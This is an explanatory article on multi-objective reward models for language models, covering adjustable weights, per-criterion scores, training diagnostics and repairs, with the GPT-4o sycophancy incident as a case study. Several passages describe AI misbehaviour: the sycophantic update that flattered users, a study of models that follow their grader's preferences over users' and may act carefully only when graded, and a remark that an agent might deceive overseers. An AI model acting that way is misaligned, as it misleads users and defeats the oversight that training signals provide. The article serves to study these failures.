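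Even a model that follows weights perfectly can be awkward to steer, because a small change in the weights of a sum can switch the best policy from A to C. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization, the rule that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, avoids these jumps. Each weighting then has exactly one best set of average scores, and those scores change gradually with the weights. The proof covers problems with a limited number of situations and actions, and the experiments used control tasks rather than language models. The same property would be useful in an adjustable assistant, because users expect small adjustments to have small effects.

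Some fronts also fall short of the best achievable tradeoffs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that existing techniques consistently failed to reach the true front on artificial data where that front was known. If a model falls short in this way, a user could get exactly the balance they asked for and still miss an answer that was better on every criterion.

### Who should set the weights

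Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not decide important tradeoffs by themselves. An engineer who writes a single reward has to guess both what the people affected want and how the reward will change behavior. Doubling the reward for a power plant's output, for example, doesn't necessarily double the output. If decision makers can see several finished policies and their results, they don't have to rely on either guess.

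Another argument for letting users choose is fairness. Wang and colleagues point out that training on one reward tends to favor the average user, so people with unusual preferences get answers that suit someone else. Users generally know better than a developer how long, technical, and warm an answer should be. A bad choice mostly affects the user who made it, and they can try again.

This argument is weaker for criteria that protect other people. Someone who wants help with a crime would set the weight on harmlessness to zero, and the victim has no say in the weighting. Several of the experiments above still let the user trade harmlessness for helpfulness. Soups carry an additional risk because one of the stored specialists was trained only on helpfulness, so anyone who obtains it has a model without the harmlessness training.

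A developer can keep the protective criteria fixed and let users adjust the others. In the medical example, an answer with a safety score below 0.5 could get a reward of 0, while other answers get a weighted sum of accuracy and completeness, with weights the user chooses. No user can then get C. A user gets A if completeness has less than 60 percent of the weight, and B if it has more. Requiring a minimum weight on safety would protect people less, because high scores on the other criteria could still make up for a low safety score.

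Many criteria are hard to classify as either adjustable or fixed. A patient may reasonably accept a risk to their own health in return for fuller information, but there is usually no way to tell whether the person asking is the patient, a worried parent or someone who wants to poison a relative. A hospital can verify who is using its tool, so it could safely allow doctors a wider range of settings than a public assistant offers. Patients using the same tool could still adjust the length and reading level of its answers. Accuracy should probably stay fixed in both the hospital tool and the public assistant, since few users have a good reason to want more errors, and false answers can spread to others.

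These methods postpone the tradeoff and change who makes it, but they don't avoid it. Roijers and colleagues observe that choosing a policy always involves combining its scores into one overall judgment, even if only in the user's head. A patient who picks A from a list has put safety ahead of completeness for that question, whether or not anyone wrote down a weight.

Even when users can set the weights, the developer decides which criteria are adjustable, how far each setting goes and what the defaults are. Most people will probably never change the settings, so the default weights, which the developer has to choose before release, will shape most answers.

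## What separate scores do for transparency and later correction

When a model gives bad answers, separate scores can help developers find the cause and fix it, even if they trained the model on a single reward. The scores show why an answer got its reward. If developers log them during training, the scores can also show which criterion drove a training update, but they don't explain why the trained model behaves as it does.

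### Why an answer got its reward

A developer can easily break a weighted sum into its parts. With equal weights, C's reward of 0.77 consists of 0.33 for accuracy, 0.33 for completeness and 0.10 for safety. Compared with A, C gains 0.20 from completeness, loses 0.20 from safety and gains 0.03 from accuracy. The developer can see that C's thoroughness exactly offset its dangerous instructions, so C won because it was slightly more accurate.

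Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot uses a single value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. If it keeps separate values, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5 percent more likely. If the owner thinks the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, its estimate needs correcting. If the owner accepts the estimate but thinks the risk was worth taking, the weights need correcting. Similarly, a developer who thinks C's reward is too high can't tell from the total whether the safety score or the safety weight is wrong.

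In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that makes this kind of explanation simple. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The reward is the mean of the five scores, so losing a point on any of them, such as clarity, always lowers the reward by 0.2.

The team first trained a language model on about 95,000 comparisons as an ordinary single-score reward model and then froze it. They fitted five probes, simple formulas that compute a score from the model's internal activations, to ratings that two other language models had given to 18,800 answers. The model processes each answer once for all five probes, so the separate scores add little computation.

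ArmoRM also adds up scores, but its gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, so a developer has to store the weights along with the scores. The gate is a neural network with three hidden layers, so the developer can see that safety got little weight on a prompt but not why. The correction for verbosity also makes the reward harder to explain, because it makes every criterion's contribution depend partly on length.

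### What separate scores cost in accuracy

An explanation is little use if the reward model ranks answers badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, observe that reward models with several scores often do worse than single-score models. They attribute this to data, because careful ratings on several criteria are harder to collect in large numbers than comparisons.

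ProbeRM allows a comparison with the same data. The table gives its average accuracy on four tests of choosing the better answer.

| Reward model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on comparisons only | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| One probe, trained on the average of the five ratings | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Five probes, averaged | 66.0% | 68.1% |

The five probes did slightly better than the single probe, so separate scores did not reduce accuracy here. The gap should be small because averaging the predictions of five linear formulas fitted by least squares gives the same result as fitting one formula to the average rating. ProbeRM's probes differ from this only in details, such as limiting each score to the range from 1 to 5. The larger improvement over the model in the first row comes from the additional ratings, which a single-score model can also use.

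Results for ArmoRM are mixed. It averaged 60.0 percent in the same four tests, while three single-score models of similar size averaged 57.3, 63.9 and 64.7 percent. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of separate scores. On RewardBench, ArmoRM did better overall than the single-score model it was built on. Its accuracy was higher on difficult chat questions (76.8 versus 65.1 percent) and reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4 percent), but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 versus 99.4 percent).

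Zhang and colleagues trained one model to produce both a single score, learned from comparisons, and separate scores, learned from HelpSteer2 ratings. Each kind of training improved the other kind of score. They tested the model on prompts unlike those in its training data, where reward models are easier to exploit. When the team trained on the joint model's rewards, the answers steadily improved, as measured by a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. Averaging the scores of separately trained single-score and multi-score models was less reliable, and it did worse than the single-score model alone at picking the best of many answers.

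In these experiments, the joint model's single score worked about as well as an average of all its scores. A developer could therefore train on the single score and keep the others for diagnosis, but those other scores would no longer add up to the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a high single score guarantees a minimum for the average of the separate scores. An answer with a high average can still score low on one criterion. Of the three medical answers, for example, C has the highest average and the lowest safety score.

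### Which criterion drove an update

Knowing an answer's scores isn't enough to explain its effect on training, because the advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. For GRPO with a weighted sum, the advantage splits into one part per criterion:

contribution of criterion i = wᵢ × (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With A, B and C as the group and equal weights, the contributions are:

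| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.31 | −1.23 | +1.39 | +0.46 |
| B | −1.08 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −1.39 |
| C | +0.77 | +1.54 | −1.39 | +0.93 |

The update makes C more likely mainly because of its completeness score and despite its safety score. A developer who logged only the advantages would see +0.93 and might assume that C was good in every way. Logging each quality's contribution adds a few numbers per answer. The developer can also calculate the contributions later from the stored scores, weights and groups, but not from stored totals alone.

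Such a log can reveal updates that nobody intended. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when correctness is only one part of the reward. Suppose correctness, format and length are pass-or-fail criteria worth one point each. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets 1 point, and two wrong answers that pass on both get 2 points each. GRPO then makes the correct answer less likely. The log would show that correctness raised the correct answer's advantage and the other two criteria lowered it.

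*V-Rubrics* (2026) standardizes each rubric item's scores separately, as GDPO does. Where possible, the judge also identifies the sentence that supports its verdict, and the item then affects only the text up to that sentence. This makes updates easier to trace, because a developer can see which item affected which part of the answer.

These contributions describe the push on each answer, not the resulting change in the model. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also affects the update, and a push toward one answer changes the probabilities of others. To find out how an update for completeness affects safety, the developer has to compare the directions in which the two criteria push the model's parameters, or test the model again.

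### Why the model behaves as it does

OpenAI traced an odd habit in its models to a single reward, but found that the reward explained only part of it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company noticed that "Nerdy", a personality users could select, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins.

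Researchers then compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, was higher for the goblin outputs in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined. A separate score for this style made the cause much easier to find than a total alone would have.

But the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, and the habit had grown at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from one setting to others during training. Reusing the model's outputs as training examples could then have reinforced it. The evidence came from counting the words in outputs and searching the training data. The reward scores couldn't have shown the spread, because they covered only the setting where the reward applied.

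A model can also earn good scores for a bad reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader prefers. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents that gave them opposite beliefs about the grader, then measured how far their behavior diverged. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Two models could therefore have the same safety scores during training even if one is careful only when it expects someone to grade its safety.

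### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

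According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal probably also pushed toward sycophancy directly, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

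Adding a signal to a combined reward can weaken the signals already in it. Suppose the primary signal has a variance of 1, the other signals have a combined variance of 0.25, and there is no correlation between them. The primary signal then accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the reward. If the developer adds an uncorrelated feedback signal with a variance of 1, the primary signal's share falls to 44 percent. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

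OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

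OpenAI already had separate signals rather than a single opaque score, but it doesn't say whether it tracked how much each one influenced training. A log of that influence could have shown the primary signal's share falling. It could also have identified answers that users liked but that scored poorly on the primary signal. Reading a few dozen of those answers might have revealed the flattery before the release.

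But the log would have had no entry for sycophancy. It would have shown user approval rising, which looks like success, and the trial with real users also looked like success. The log also couldn't have shown how memory affected real conversations, and OpenAI says memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. And a developer can overrule a warning from a log just as OpenAI overruled its testers. A direct test for sycophancy would probably have been more useful, and OpenAI has since said it would add one. That test works equally well whether training uses one reward or several.

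### Changing the weights afterwards

Suppose a developer discovers that the medical model gives too many answers like C and wants to put more weight on safety. If safety has a weight of w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the rewards are:

- A: 0.65 + 0.25w
- B: 0.60
- C: 1.00 − 0.70w

A and C tie when 0.95w = 0.35, so A wins when w is above about 0.368. At that threshold, w is one-sixth larger than the weight on each of the other criteria, as before.

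| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.600 | 0.767 | C |
| 0.368 | 0.742 | 0.600 | 0.742 | A and C tie |
| 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.720 | A |

A developer who stored the separate scores can re-rank the whole dataset this way without asking anyone to rate an answer again. With only the totals, the developer would need new ratings. For example, an answer that scored 0.7 for accuracy, 0.7 for completeness and 0.9 for safety has the same equally weighted total as C, 0.767. When the weight on safety rises to 0.4, that answer's reward should rise to 0.78 and C's should fall to 0.72, but their stored totals are identical, so the developer can't tell which reward to raise.

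Separate scores also let the developer try another combining rule or look for a better balance. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. In the first study, a single reward covering both goals gave acceptable results. In the second, trying several ways of combining the goals led to some better controllers.

The data company Argilla used separate scores to repair UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on four qualities and also gave each an overall score. Argilla found an answer that had the top overall score of 10 despite a very negative written critique. It then found hundreds of similar errors and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. While working on a fix, Argilla ranked the answers by the average of their four separate ratings instead of by the overall score.

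This changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases, according to the description of the resulting model, Notus, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only around 3 percent of the dataset was faulty, so most of the changes probably came from using a different measure of quality. The team trained Notus with the recipe for an existing model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and Notus scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers.

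The same dataset shows that stored scores can't make up for a quality that was never rated. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that turning UltraFeedback's ratings into one preferred answer forces a choice between helpfulness and safety when they conflict. No weighting of the four ratings can put safety first, because none of them measures it. The researchers had to score 500 examples again to study the problem.

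Re-ranking also chooses only among the answers in the dataset. At a weight of 0.4, A is the best of the three medical answers, but a model trained with that weight might produce a new answer, not yet scored, that is as safe as A and more complete.

### Adapting to changed goals

Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards can make the agent itself easier to correct. An agent that sees each component can learn about many possible goals while it pursues the current one, then switch almost immediately when its goals change. For example, it could learn how to give safe answers even while the current weights favor complete ones. An agent that has seen only a single reward has no basis for adapting to a change in goals.

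One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment in which the response depends on what went wrong. If the tradeoff was wrong, the overseer selects a different policy from a set prepared in advance. If the agent misjudged the consequences for some objective, it needs more training. If the designers left out an objective, they have to change the system itself. The agent can also refer a decision to people when it is unsure which tradeoff they would want.

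The rapid switch works only if the developer has trained for many tradeoffs in advance, as with the adjustable models discussed earlier. Keeping a log of separate scores doesn't give this ability to a policy trained on one weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues expect an agent with several objectives to be more transparent than one with a single objective, though they acknowledge that a highly intelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

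### What each repair costs

Separate scores make some repairs much cheaper and leave the cost of others unchanged.

| Repair | What it takes | Do separate scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | No |
| Restore an earlier model | About a day for GPT-4o | No |
| Re-rank stored answers | A short calculation | Yes, and totals aren't enough |
| Change the reward model's weights | From editing a number to training a small network | Yes |
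| Add a criterion | New ratings for that criterion | Partly |
| Retrain the policy | Another training run | Only in choosing the new reward |

The fastest repairs don't address the cause, but they limit the harm while the developer works on a better fix. A new system prompt leaves the learned habit in place, and restoring an earlier model removes the update's improvements along with its faults.

Changing how much each score counts toward the reward can take very little work or computation. With ProbeRM, the developer would replace the equal weights with others. In ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues trained the part that predicts the 19 scores on an ordinary processor and the gate on a single graphics card, because they had saved the underlying model's activations. If the reward model has only one score, the developer has to collect comparisons that reflect the new priorities and retrain the model.

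Adding a criterion takes more work. ProbeRM's training and validation data include 20,000 answers, each rated by two models, so rating the same number of answers on a sixth criterion would require 40,000 new ratings. The five existing probes could stay unchanged, but each would contribute a sixth of the reward instead of a fifth.

These changes to the data or the reward model don't affect the deployed policy, which learned from the old reward. The developer has to train the policy again to correct it, and the fix can come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged mentions of goblins and filtered such mentions out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. The habit appeared in that model too, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

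### When separate scores mislead

A score may measure more than its name suggests. The ratings may have a halo effect, and the reward model can also mix up the criteria. The ProbeRM team tested for this mixing by making 200 good answers worse in one respect at a time. A language model made the edits, and people checked and corrected them. On average, the score for the targeted criterion always fell the most, but the other scores fell too.

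| Edit | Change in accuracy score | Change in clarity score | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Less clear | −0.63 | −0.93 | −0.73 |

Making an answer less clear lowered its accuracy score about four times as much as making it less accurate did. Some of the difference could be justified, because the edits may not have been equally severe and a muddled answer may really be less accurate. In 12 percent of cases, though, the less accurate version got a higher accuracy score than the original.

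A developer who relied on the scores' names could therefore make a correction that hardly works. With equal weights, the edits that reduced clarity lowered the reward 7.2 times as much as the edits that reduced accuracy. Doubling the weight on the accuracy score only brings that ratio down to 6.5, because the accuracy score also responds strongly to clarity. The accuracy score would then have a third of the total weight, but the model would still have a much stronger incentive to write clearly than to get the facts right.

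Separate scores don't show how an answer did on criteria that nobody included, however carefully the developer logs the rest. ProbeRM, for example, has no safety score. Its five criteria come from 70 pairs of answers to general questions, and only one of the 25 more detailed criteria behind them mentions disallowed content. If C did well on accuracy and coverage, a developer looking at the five scores might see nothing wrong. Separate scores can even create false confidence, because they look like a complete account of quality.

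Separate scores also leave developers with more decisions to make without much scrutiny. A developer can set the weight on safety to 0.36 to favor C or 0.37 to favor A, and either number looks reasonable by itself. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the choice of criteria matters too. In ProbeRM, both compliance and coverage reward an answer for dealing with every part of a request, so completeness influences two of the five scores. A longer list of scores also produces more false alarms. If a developer watches 20 independent scores, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one.

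An overall judgment can catch problems that no one has named. Before the GPT-4o release, the testers' vague sense that something was off was a better warning than the company's measurements. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good. A developer can collect overall ratings alongside the separate scores and look for answers where the two disagree. If raters dislike an answer that scores well on every criterion, they may have made a mistake, or the list may be missing a criterion.
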